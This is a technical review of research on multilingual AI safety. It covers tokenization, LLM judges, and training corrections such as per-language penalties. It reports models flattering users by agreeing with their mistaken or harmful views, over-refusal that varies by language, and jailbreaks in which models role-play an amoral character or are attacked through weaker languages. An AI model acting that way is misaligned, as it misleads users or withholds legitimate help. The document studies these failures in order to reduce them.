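For straightforward requests in Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, Claude's gap with English had nearly closed by early 2026, and in some cases reversed. The evidence does not cover Swahili, Telugu or Odia, or harder requests in any of the six languages tested. Anthropic describes the standard tests as nearly saturated, meaning that recent models score close to the maximum, and it ran the more difficult version for Opus 4.6 only in English. The tests also count any response that does not assist with the harm as harmless, so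 a confused reply would pass. This probably matters little for Claude in Korean or French, but it could matter in a language the model handles poorly.

Models can also differ between languages in ways that refusal rates do not capture. The Decoder reports an Anthropic study in which Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and more inclined to question users' assumptions in English and Russian. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports that in Indonesian, Claude tended to carry out requests without mentioning its uncertainty. A mistaken user may therefore get less correction in one language than in another.

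### Errors from translation and automated judges

Most large evaluations use a language model to judge the responses, and it may be less reliable in some languages. In the joint test, its verdicts differed from those of human annotators on 18.9 per cent of responses in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. The rate was between 6.7 and 8.9 per cent in Farsi, French and Korean, and 5 per cent or less in the other four languages. The disagreement in Japanese is large enough to hide or create a gap between languages as big as the one the annotators found.

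The judge and the human annotator disagreed most often over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a model explained what a DNA test on a named person's hair would require and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it. The judge often missed such cases, so automated scores would tend to make models look safer than they are.

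*IndicSafe* also found that its judge erred more often by passing unsafe responses (33 in a sample of 400) than by flagging harmless ones (15). The judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Human annotators agreed with one another at only 0.67, so much of the disagreement probably comes from prompts that are hard to classify in any language.

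Translation adds further uncertainty. For Cantonese, the translation software kept slipping into Mandarin and simplified characters, and a native speaker had to correct the prompts extensively. The annotators judged the responses by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and by those standards some prompts no longer tested misuse. Even with a correct translation, refusal rates may not be comparable, because a count of explicit refusals could miss indirect ones. Vij and colleagues note that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to be indirect because a flat rejection would seem impolite.

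These problems do not fully account for the differences between languages. In the joint test, when a response was acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse, the annotators attributed more than 80 per cent of the mismatches to real differences in content.

### Which differences persist across models

The most consistent difference between languages is how often models give incoherent or unclear responses. These were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili in the joint test, and in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi in *IndicSafe*. The 200-token cap may have inflated the *IndicSafe* result. Both studies also found that a model can treat the same request differently after translation, even when neither language is safer on average.

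Whether a model gives more harmful help in a particular language depends much more on the model. Korean is the clearest case. It was among the weakest languages on jailbreaking in the joint test, and also in the MPO experiments for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training. Yet Opus 4.6 gave harmful responses less often in Korean than in English. The tests differ in difficulty, so their scores are not directly comparable, but Sonnet 4.5 was tested on the same prompts as Opus 4.6 and gave harmful responses more often in Korean than in English. Over-refusal varies similarly. Mistral 7B performed worst in Punjabi, and Qwen1.5 in Hindi. A language's script and supply of online text are the same for every model, so they cannot explain these reversals unless developers also built or trained the models differently.

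## Does tokenization explain the differences?

Languages that take many tokens usually also have little training text, so either could explain weaker safety. The most direct attempt to blame the tokenizer is *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh et al., 2026). It measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whatever the facts, in 38 languages and concluded that high fertility drives alignment failure in languages with little training data.

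### Sycophancy in 38 languages

The researchers tested six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters on 33 topics, from diet and entertainment to drug use and revenge. Each topic had 150 prompts per language, which gives 188,100 comparisons per model and about 1.1 million in all. For each prompt, the researchers supplied two fixed answers, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or declining, and recorded which one the model scored as more probable. Because the models wrote no answers of their own, a nonsense reply could not be counted as a safe one. In one example, a user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks whether taxation is basically theft. One answer agrees, and the other says that evading taxes is illegal.

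The languages fell into three tiers: 19 with plenty of text, 14 with less, and five that are almost absent from the usual instruction data (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia). The table shows what percentage of the time each model preferred the agreeing answer.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
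| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

All six models were more sycophantic in the last tier than in the first. The gap hardly depended on the topic. For Qwen it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that models give no extra protection on safety-critical topics. But a model that can't understand the prompt would show the same pattern, because it couldn't tell a dangerous topic from a harmless one.

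Translation is another possible cause. The team used three translation systems, one only for high-resource languages and another only for languages in the lower two tiers. Two fluent annotators per language checked the translations and gave the same rating about 90 per cent of the time, which makes serious errors unlikely but doesn't rule out stilted wording.

### Scores per token and per byte

The study scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, the quantity that SimPO trains on. A uniform token premium cannot change which answer scores higher, because it shrinks both averages by the same factor.

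The choice can flip if the tokenizer splits the two answers unequally. Suppose the agreeing answer has a log-probability of −40, the refusal has −36, and each takes 20 tokens. The per-token averages are −2.0 and −1.8, so the refusal scores higher. Another tokenizer splits the agreeing answer into 60 tokens and the refusal into 45, perhaps because the refusal uses more common words. If the log-probabilities stay the same, the averages are −0.67 and −0.80, and the agreeing answer scores higher. The model would count as sycophantic on this prompt although it still gives the refusal the higher probability.

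A score per byte avoids this:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{\log_2 \pi(y \mid x)}{\text{number of bytes in } y}.$$

The number of bytes depends only on the text, so tokenization can affect the score only by changing the probability. If the two answers above are equally long in bytes, the refusal gets the better score with both tokenizers.

Bytes are not neutral between languages, though. Meister (2026) notes in *TokEval*, a set of measures for comparing tokenizers, that measuring text length in bytes penalizes scripts with longer encodings. Scoring a model in bits per byte has the opposite bias. A translation with the same total log-probability but three times as many bytes gets a third of the bits per byte, so it looks easier to predict. Comparing total log-probabilities for translated sentences is fairer across languages. The problem mostly disappears when choosing between two answers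 in one language.

The scoring rule can change a measured gap considerably even when the tokenizers are equally efficient. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish machine translation of it. Each model had its own tokenizer, and both tokenizers averaged about five characters per token. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

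| Scoring rule | English | Spanish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | 71.6 | 66.3 | 5.3 |
| Average per character | 66.6 | 60.7 | 5.9 |
| Average per token | 65.7 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| Answer written by the model | 33.1 | 33.2 | −0.1 |

Averaging per token, as the sycophancy study did, gives the largest gap. The last row is not directly comparable to the others, because that test also gave the models five worked examples and a prompt in their own language. Those changes alone reduce the gap in total log-probability from 5.3 to 1.8 points. When Janeiro and colleagues then scored several paraphrases of every option and kept the most probable one, a method they call ParaEval, the gap became −0.3.

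A forced choice between fixed answers therefore also measures how familiar the wording is. The sycophancy study used one machine-translated wording per answer, and unfamiliar wording is probably a bigger problem in Lao than in Spanish.

### Rates near and above 50 per cent

A model with no preference would pick the agreeing answer half the time, so Qwen's increase from 26 to 45 per cent may mean only that it stopped preferring disagreement. Its rate would be 45 per cent if it picked at random on 80 per cent of the prompts in the last tier and behaved on the rest as it does in high-resource languages. For Llama, picking at random on 43 per cent of the prompts would be enough to produce its rate.

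Guessing does not explain all of the results. Aya, Mistral and Sarvam-M average 55 to 57 per cent in the last tier, and several models exceed 70 per cent on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. With 150 prompts per topic, the standard error is about four points, so a rate of 70 per cent is far above chance and means the models favour the agreeing answer in these cases.

It is less clear that the models favour the agreeing answer for its meaning. In the published examples, the agreeing answers start with "Yes" and repeat much of the user's own phrasing. A model that barely knows Khmer may still assign high probability to repeated words. Putting the same two answers after a prompt that expresses no opinion would show how much of the preference comes from the answers themselves, but Shah and colleagues report no such control.

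### Separating fertility from training data

The claim about fertility rests on weaker evidence than the claim about resource tiers. The study's regressions predict sycophancy from tier, language family and script, but not from fertility. Adding family and script raises the share of variance explained by 18 to 31 percentage points. However, 13 of the 18 scripts in the 38-language sample are each used by only one language. A separate coefficient for such a script fits that language's score exactly, whatever caused the score.

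Shah and colleagues consider fertility only in separate plots against sycophancy. They report strong correlations for the general-purpose models but not for Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose tokenizers they describe as built to handle Indian scripts efficiently. Both models do well in low-resource Indian languages and badly in the last tier, which they call "causal evidence" for the role of vocabulary. But the two models also differ from the others in their training data, which Shah and colleagues elsewhere name as the variable that matters.

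The lack of correlation counts against the claim that fertility drives sycophancy. If it did, a tokenizer that lowered fertility in Hindi would also lower sycophancy there, and Khmer would stay high on both, so fertility and sycophancy would still correlate strongly within each model.

The fertility measure adds to the doubt because it treats spaces as word boundaries. Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five languages in the last tier, do not put spaces between words, so a "word" in them may be a whole phrase with a very high token count.

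Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, put fertility and a measure of training data into the same regression. They studied Qwen3-32B's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each of 31 languages, they averaged the activations when the model answered as itself and subtracted the average when it played roles such as a soldier or an alien. The difference is a direction in activation space from role-play to the model's usual assistant persona.

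If the model had one assistant persona for all languages, these directions would nearly coincide. Their cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, where 1 means identical. Repeating the procedure gave a similarity of 0.969 between two English directions and 0.886 between two Swahili ones, so noise explains little of the difference. The length of each direction reflects how far apart the assistant and the roles are. The table relates both length and similarity to fertility and to the language's share of pages in Common Crawl.

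| | Similarity to English | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with web share | 0.774 | 0.904 |
| Correlation with fertility | −0.875 | −0.755 |
| Web share, controlling for fertility | 0.485 (p = 0.002) | 0.758 (p < 0.001) |
| Fertility, controlling for web share | −0.429 (p = 0.005) | Not significant (p = 0.544) |

Once the regression includes web share, fertility no longer predicts the length of the direction, but it still predicts the similarity to English. The remaining link could be a tokenizer effect, since averaging activations over many small fragments might blur what they represent. It could also come from Qwen's training data. Common Crawl is only a proxy for that data, and if Alibaba trained the tokenizer on similar text, fertility may carry information about the data that the proxy lacks.

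Chinese may also contribute. Its similarity to English is only 0.621 despite its large share of the web. Yoo and colleagues measured fertility as tokens per character, which tends to be high for Chinese even though its token premium is low.

Token premiums alone do not reproduce the ranking. Hindi's premium on Qwen3's tokenizer is more than twice Swahili's, yet Swahili's direction is the least similar to the English one.

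The direction does affect safety. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, each with a jailbreak that asks it to play an amoral character. Pushing the model's activations away from the assistant persona raised the share of responses that gave clearly harmful help from 51 to 58 per cent. Using a language's own direction instead of the English one changed that share by only about two percentage points on average, so the differences in geometry may have a small practical effect.

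It is also hard to tell whether tokenization explains differences in accuracy. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fertility with accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions in 16 African languages, using ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 regressions, one for each model and subject. The slope was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correction for the number of tests. The steepest slope was a loss of 18.5 percentage points per additional token per word, for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics. The 50 results are not independent, since they reuse the same languages, and Lundin and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of fertility from that of the amount of training data.

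Two models in their results, DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1, share a base model and a tokenizer. V3 averaged 54.0 per cent in the African languages and R1 averaged 67.1, while English rose only from 88.4 to 90.0. Further training and longer reasoning can therefore narrow an accuracy gap substantially without any change in tokenization. That makes it harder to believe Shah and colleagues' conclusion that an inefficient tokenizer permanently caps how safe a model can be in a language.

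### Experiments that change only the tokenizer

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers have to train models that are otherwise the same. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, every model had the same architecture (about 1.27 billion parameters), training mixture (text in 31 languages), token budget (about 9.2 billion) and optimizer settings. The researchers also retrained some models from different random starting points to see how much results vary by chance. Any difference between two models in the same language that is larger than this variation must come from the tokenizer.

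In tests on translated sentences, changing the tokenizer changed bits per byte (lower means better prediction) by more than chance variation in all 31 languages. The results varied more between tokenizers in languages with less training text (rank correlation −0.52). Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text made prediction worse in every language, with the largest losses in Chinese (0.264 bits per byte) and Korean (0.088). So a badly chosen tokenizer does harm a model's performance in a language, and languages with little data are the most vulnerable.

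However, giving such a language more of the vocabulary did not help in one experiment. Meister and colleagues gave the largest shares of the tokenizer's training text to the languages with the least text in the model's own training data. Tamil received the largest share, which should have reduced the number of tokens it needs, but the model's predictions for Tamil worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, more than for any other language. When the model saw no document twice, they still worsened by 0.14 bits per byte. Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn what the new vocabulary entries mean. A language's fertility can therefore fall while the model gets worse at the language.

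The fixed token budget also complicates the link with fertility, because a model whose tokenizer splits text finely trains on less text. Meister and colleagues tried four adjustments for the amount of text, and the link between compression and prediction was significant under only one. Meister's earlier comparison of 29 tokenizers also found little sign of a fertility effect. Averaged over the trained languages, the correlation between fertility and bits per byte was a nonsignificant 0.22. Rényi efficiency, a measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary, had a correlation of −0.80 with bits per byte.

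Segmentation can still change the probability of a particular string. Meister cites an experiment by Lesci and colleagues (2025), which found that giving a string its own vocabulary entry instead of two tokens could raise its probability up to 17-fold, or 2.8 nats in log probability. The KL penalty's invariance to finer splitting therefore may not hold for a model retrained with another tokenizer.

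Janeiro and colleagues also retrained their 1-billion-parameter Spanish model with a tokenizer trained on Spanish instead of Llama's. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, accuracy rose from 52.7 to 56.6 per cent, close to the English model's 57.7. On ARC-Easy it rose only from 53.3 to 55.8, compared with 67.6 for English. Training on a translation of the English text then raised it to 60.7. The new tokenizer closed most of the gap with English on HellaSwag but less than a fifth of it on ARC-Easy. The tokenizer's gains partly reflect extra training text, because it fitted more Spanish into the same token budget.

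None of these results measures alignment strength. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and the test scores measure its knowledge. Neither experiment included preference training or tests of whether the models refuse harmful requests. A model that predicts Tamil better may learn to refuse in Tamil more easily, but it may also interpret harmful requests more accurately and give more useful help with them. To measure the effect on alignment, researchers would have to give the same alignment training to models that differ only in their tokenizer, then compare their behaviour.

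### Rival explanations and what they predict

At least five explanations could account for weaker safety in a high-premium language. They make different predictions, although more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Little alignment data in the language | Adding safety examples in that language narrows the gap with the tokenizer unchanged |
| Weak comprehension | The model also fails harmless tasks, writes nonsense and scores near 50 per cent in forced choices |
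| Poor reward model | The gap narrows when human ratings or a checking program replace the reward model |
| Harmful segmentation | Models trained on the same text with a finer tokenizer behave less safely |
| Unequal loss weights | The gap changes with the divisor in the loss and depends on training several languages together |

The explanation based on alignment data has the most direct experimental support. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, DPO on a few hundred preference pairs more than halved successful attacks on Llama in Bengali without changing the tokenizer. In Swahili, however, DPO barely helped. The Bengali improvement doesn't prove that missing data caused the weakness, since extra examples may also compensate for poor comprehension or bad segmentation.

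Weak comprehension could explain the incoherent replies in the joint evaluation and *IndicSafe*, and the sycophancy rates that approach 50 per cent. It is a weaker explanation where a model shows a clear preference for the harmful answer, as some do in Khmer and Lao, unless repeated wording accounts for that preference.

A poor reward model could mislead training in a language it handles badly, but results can be uneven even without one. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler and colleagues used rewards that a program could check, and training in one language still damaged performance in others.

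Unequal loss weights can matter only for languages that appear in alignment training. If all the alignment data are in English, no Khmer token enters the loss, so no choice of divisor can give Khmer too little weight. The sycophancy study found its highest rates in languages that are almost absent from instruction data, so distorted per-token penalties on Khmer or Lao answers are unlikely to explain those rates. Such distortions are more plausible in languages with a high premium and a substantial share of the alignment data, though the evidence for these languages from Zhao and colleagues' comparison of SimPO with DPO is mixed.

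Existing models allow a partial test, since Hindi, Basque and Wolof have almost the same premium on OpenAI's o200k tokenizer but very different amounts of text online. If token counts were the main cause, a model with that tokenizer should be about equally safe in all three. If data or comprehension were the main cause, it should be safest in Hindi and least safe in Wolof.

Testing a model before and after alignment training would help distinguish the two tokenizer explanations. If segmentation weakens a model's ability in a language, the base model should already do worse on ordinary tasks in that language. Unequal loss weights would have no effect until alignment training begins.

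## Ways to correct the imbalance

Developers can correct for token counts in the training objective, or change the tokenizer so that the counts differ less across languages. Correcting the objective takes little extra training, but each correction fixes only one term, so a run with a corrected loss can still have an uncorrected length limit. Changing the tokenizer affects every term at once but requires much more training.

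### Constant divisors and premium scaling

The simplest correction is to divide the policy loss by a constant $M$, as Dr. GRPO does, instead of by response length. The loss then gives the log-probabilities of an English answer and its translation the same weight. Summing the KL penalty has a similar effect. However, clipping still permits more total change in the translation, and the summed penalty still includes any drift that grows with the number of tokens.

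This correction makes the gradient noisier. If the translation's extra tokens are as uncertain as the English ones and their errors are independent, the translation's gradient is $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.7) times as noisy as the English one. The benefit for multilingual training is derived mathematically, since Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO's constant divisor without comparing languages.

Methods that need an average, such as SimPO, can keep it and convert the token count to its English equivalent:

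$$\tilde{T} = \frac{T}{P_L}.$$

In the SimPO example, the 300-token answers then count as 100 tokens. If their total log-probabilities match the English ones, the correction restores the English margin of 0.40 and the English push. If their averages per token match instead, the correction overshoots and the margin becomes 1.20, three times the English value.

A single premium per language is also too crude for mixed content. Suppose a 300-token answer has 150 tokens of prose in a language with a premium of 3 and 150 tokens of code, which would take the same number of tokens in an English answer. The English version would take 50 + 150 = 200 tokens, but dividing all 300 by 3 gives 100. Any error in the premium also affects the corrected token count. Published figures for Yoruba on o200k range from 2.37 to 3.14, a difference of about a third.

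Scaling the loss by a language's tokenization premium is also derived from theory and has no published test. Goyal and Ray scaled output caps this way, but in evaluation, not in training. MPO's results give reason for caution, because a target near the one that premium scaling would give left Llama less safe.

### A separate KL coefficient for each language

A developer can also replace $\beta$ in the KL-penalized objective with a separate coefficient $\beta_L$ for each language. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for the best policy under the original objective. This formula still holds with $\beta_L$ as long as the prompt determines the language. If the coefficient depended on the language of each sampled answer, the penalty would no longer be a KL divergence and the formula would fail.

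The right coefficient $\beta_L$ depends on how the software computes the penalty. If it averages only the KL over tokens, and both languages shift by the same total, the right value is $\beta_L = P_L\,\beta_{\mathrm{en}}$. In the 12-nat example, this raises the coefficient from 5 to 15, so the penalty is 15 × 0.04 = 0.6, the same as in English. A summed penalty needs no correction when the totals are equal. If drift per token is equal instead, a developer who uses a summed penalty and regards that drift as harmless would set $\beta_L = \beta_{\mathrm{en}}/P_L$.

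Alternatively, the developer can set a target $\kappa_L$ for each language, in nats per answer, and let the software adjust the coefficient:

$$\beta_L \leftarrow \beta_L \exp\left( \eta\, \frac{\mathrm{KL}_L - \kappa_L}{\kappa_L} \right),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. This equalizes the measured shift without assuming anything about drift, but equal shifts need not mean equal changes in behaviour. The measurements are also noisy, since a batch of 64 prompts in eleven languages has only about six prompts per language.

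The other drawback is that separate coefficients are hard to tune. Trying two values in each of eleven languages gives 2,048 combinations, so in practice a developer would tune one coefficient and derive the others from the premiums. The correction may also bring little benefit. *OneQuery* (2026), a multilingual system for interpreting shopping searches, compared coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1 shared by all languages. The larger one lowered scores by between 0.13 and 1.12 points, depending on the task. If a tenfold change lowers scores by about a point, the effect of a threefold correction could be hard to detect, at least on tasks of this kind.

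The nearest published relative of a per-language coefficient applies to length. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, score answers in several languages with a reward taken from an English-aligned model:

$$R = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha_L\, |y|.$$

One correction is to fit $\alpha_L$ separately for each language, so that the highest- and lowest-scoring answers have the same average length, while keeping $\beta$ at 0.1. This can compensate for a token premium without anyone having to measure it. For example, if every answer in a language becomes three times as long and nothing else changes, the fitted $\alpha_L$ falls to a third of its previous value.

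They trained Llama 3 8B on 3,000 prompts in each of English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. After one round, the length penalty raised the average length-controlled win rate from 14.3 to 16.5 per cent but lowered the ordinary win rate from 23.1 to 21.9 per cent. The ablation only compares training with and without the penalty, so it doesn't show whether five fitted values work better than one shared value. The fitted $\alpha_L$ also doesn't correct the term in the training loss that averages the preferred answer's log-probability over its length.

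### Bytes, characters, words or translations

A loss can also divide a text's log-probability by its number of bytes, as the bits-per-byte score does, or by its number of characters. Both divisors are independent of the tokenizer, but some scripts use more bytes per character than others. The greeting "namaste" takes 7 bytes in Latin letters and 18 in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, where it has six characters of three bytes each (Unicode counts vowel signs as characters). If a model gives both spellings a log-probability of −9 nats, the averages are −1.29 per byte in Latin letters and −0.50 in Devanagari. A loss that divides by bytes would therefore weight the Latin spelling 2.6 times as heavily as the Devanagari one. The averages per character are much closer, at −1.29 and −1.50.

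Switching from tokens to bytes can make the imbalance worse. Suppose a Hindi text has as many characters as its English translation, and a fifth of them are spaces and other one-byte characters. The Hindi text then takes 2.6 times as many bytes. Hindi's token premium on o200k is only about 1.6, so the switch would increase the discount. On DeepSeek's tokenizer, where the premium is 2.90, the switch would reduce the discount slightly.

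| Unit | Main bias between languages | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Penalizes languages the tokenizer splits finely | Nothing extra |
| Bytes | Penalizes scripts with several bytes per character | Nothing extra |
| Characters | Chinese looks short because each character carries more content | A rule for counting vowel signs and accents |
| Words | Long compound words count the same as short ones | A word splitter for languages without spaces |
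| Tokens divided by premium | Wrong when the subject or mix of languages differs from the sample | Translated text for every language |

*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing languages on translated text because it holds the content fixed. But training answers have no translations, so a developer has to apply an average token premium measured on other text.

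Even within English, no unit of length is best for every task. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of scoring multiple-choice answers with 15 models. On HellaSwag, dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of characters was best for all 15. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, dividing the answer's probability by its probability without the question was best for all 15. This ratio adjusts for length without counting any unit, much as DPO's reference model does.

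### What *SimCT* tested

*SimCT* (2026) compares token and byte normalization directly, though for distillation. A small model writes answers and learns from a larger model's next-token probabilities. If the models have different tokenizers, one may split "happy" into "hap" and "py" and the other into "ha", "pp" and "y". The method compares the models on the shortest stretch of text that starts and ends at a token boundary in both tokenizers, which here is the whole word. Such stretches can contain several tokens, so the method needs a rule for scoring them.

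With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Gemma 2 2B as the student, dividing by tokens gave an average score of 32.8 over two mathematics and two coding benchmarks. Dividing by bytes gave 32.2, and not dividing gave 32.0. Dividing by tokens was best on all four benchmarks, but the margin over bytes was small. In the main experiments, the standard deviation for this pair over five training runs was between 0.25 and 0.52 points on each benchmark.

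Dividing by token count probably suits this set-up better than dividing by byte count. Tokens that both models share keep their ordinary log-probability, and only the longer stretches are divided. Dividing those stretches by tokens keeps both on the same scale, because a shared token would be divided by one, but dividing them by bytes puts the two on different scales. For example, an eight-byte stretch with two tokens and a total of −4 nats scores −2 per token or −0.5 per byte, while a shared eight-byte token with −4 nats still scores −4.

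The test also lacks the contrast between scripts that matters for multilingual alignment. The stretches were mostly short pieces of words, numbers, operators and code, with a median length of four characters. Nearly every character in such text takes one byte, so the difference in bytes per character between Devanagari and Latin hardly arises. The divisor ranks possible continuations at one point in an answer, but it does not set how strongly a whole Hindi answer counts relative to an English one. The benchmarks also measure problem-solving, not refusals or preferences.

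### Calibrating rewards when a group mixes languages

Correcting the divisor isn't enough if the reward favours a language. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in LRPO, a version of GRPO in which the model answers one question in several languages. The reward is the similarity in meaning between an answer and a reference answer, and it tends to be higher when both are in the same language.

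To correct it, they translated 30 reference answers for each pair of languages and measured how similar the translations scored. The calibrated reward is

$$r = s - \lambda\,(\mu_{ij} - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $s$ is the raw similarity, $\mu_{ij}$ is the average for equivalent answers in languages $i$ and $j$, $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average over all pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. In one example with a Korean reference, a Korean answer scored 0.937 and a more relevant Chinese one 0.934. After calibration, they scored 0.905 and 0.926, which reversed their order. The method depends on the translations, however. If they are poor, $\mu_{ij}$ is too low and answers in that language get too much reward.

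On Qwen2.5-1.5B, LRPO averaged 32.15 over five benchmarks, compared with 30.42 for ordinary GRPO. A variant that replaces each raw score with its rank among scores for the same language pair reached 31.92. Both LRPO and this variant also benefited from LRPO's method of choosing languages, and the comparison of calibration methods included no run with raw scores, so the contribution of calibration is unknown. In languages absent from training, LRPO scored slightly lower than GRPO (19.08 vs. 19.44).

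Calibration leaves GRPO's division by length in place, so a developer who mixes languages within groups would have to correct that as well.

### Tokenizers designed for more equal counts

At each merge, ordinary byte-pair encoding adds the most frequent pair in the whole training text to the vocabulary. Parity-aware encoding instead finds the language that the current vocabulary compresses worst on a small set of translated sentences, then adds the most frequent pair in that language. A hybrid version makes half the merges the ordinary way.

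Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens. With 128,000 vocabulary entries and 30 languages, the coefficient fell from 0.064 to 0.007, or to 0.015 with the hybrid version, and overall compression barely changed. They also trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The hybrid version scored higher than ordinary encoding in 14 of 22 languages and lower in six, with most differences inside the margin of error. These results are reassuring, but the test was not strong, because the Bengali scores were at or below chance with every tokenizer and the models did not use the version with the lowest inequality.

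*MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a vocabulary budget for each script and chooses the training text to match. Its tokenizer for Indian languages has 200,000 entries. It learns the first 90 per cent within words and the rest across spaces, so common phrases can become single tokens. The table shows tokens per word.

| Tokenizer | English | Hindi | Tamil | Odia | Santali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
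| Llama 4 | 1.34 | 1.83 | 5.87 | 10.51 | 9.04 |
| gpt-oss | 1.33 | 1.72 | 3.18 | 6.26 | 13.01 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 2.50 | 4.42 | 5.16 |
| MUTANT-Indic | 1.12 | 1.23 | 2.12 | 1.65 | 3.72 |

A new tokenizer doesn't change word counts, so these figures also show how token premiums change. Odia's premium falls to about a fifth of its value with Llama 4. Meitei and English both take 16 per cent fewer tokens than with Llama 4, so Meitei's premium stays the same. However, more Meitei text fits within an absolute limit, such as a cap of 4,096 tokens.

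The new tokenizer had little effect on model quality. A 1-billion-parameter model using it averaged 0.279 on English benchmarks, the same as one using Llama 4's tokenizer. On Indian-language benchmarks, it averaged 0.394, compared with 0.388 for the model using Llama 4's tokenizer.

### A separate vocabulary for each language

Modular tokenizers avoid much of the competition for vocabulary entries. In *To Each Language Its Tokenizer*, Signe, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) build one large tokenizer from which a developer can extract a 24,000-entry vocabulary for each language. The extracted tokenizers produce token counts within 4 per cent of those from tokenizers trained on a single language. For Telugu, Gemma 3 uses 61 per cent more tokens than a single-language tokenizer, and Qwen3 uses 6.3 times as many.

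Arnett and colleagues found that even single-language tokenizers produce different numbers of tokens for the same content in different languages. Modular vocabularies that match these tokenizers should therefore remove most of the largest premiums but leave a smaller gap with English.

Training has to prepare the model for combined vocabularies. When Signe and colleagues trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model with only one language's vocabulary active at a time, it scored 1.0 on translating English into Bulgarian, while a model with an ordinary shared tokenizer scored 26.1. Activating two extra vocabularies in half of the batches raised the score to 27.1, and multiple-choice scores matched those of the shared-tokenizer model. These tests covered European languages with plenty of text. Early results for low-resource languages were too noisy to interpret.

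### Extending a vocabulary and working with bytes

Developers can add entries to an existing model's vocabulary, but the old merges may stop the new tokens from forming. In an example from Signe and colleagues, the vocabulary includes the Finnish word "aikaisemmin", but earlier English merges join "e" with "m" and "m" with "in", so the tokenizer never produces the full word. A tokenizer made by joining four separately trained vocabularies in this way produced about a third more tokens than single-language tokenizers. Continuing the merge procedure on each new language in turn avoided the problem.

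The model also has to learn the new entries. Rana and colleagues replaced the whole tokenizer of Llama 3.2 1B. They set each new token's initial embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to the average of the embeddings of the old tokens it replaced, then trained only the embeddings and the output layer on 40 billion tokens. The English average stayed at 0.34 and the Indian-language average went from 0.58 to 0.57, but MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.32 to 0.29. Meister and colleagues' result for Tamil shows that the outcome can be worse when a model has too little text to learn the new entries.

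Byte-level models have no learned vocabulary. If every byte is a token, the premium is the ratio of byte counts, which is 3.94 for Shan. That is far below the 19 reported with a conventional tokenizer, but for Hindi, bytes would give a higher premium than o200k. Some newer models group bytes into larger patches based on how predictable the bytes are. The number of patches could also differ between languages, and Foroutan and colleagues describe the cross-lingual parity of such models as unstudied. A loss that averages over bytes or patches would have the same problem as one that averages over tokens.

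### Changing the tokenizer before alignment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the token-by-token KL penalty as a comparison of the policy and the reference on the same token, so both models must use the same tokenizer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the penalty rules out any output to which the reference gives zero probability. An old reference model gives zero probability to a token that its vocabulary lacks, so the penalty would rule out outputs containing that token.

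Adding an untrained entry to the reference would not solve this. Suppose the old reference writes a word as three tokens with a combined probability of 0.1, and the new policy writes it as one token with the same probability. The true shift is zero, but if the reference's untrained entry has a probability of 0.00000001, the measured log-ratio is 16.1 nats, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the policy loses 0.8 points of reward. The penalty would push the policy back towards writing the word as three tokens.

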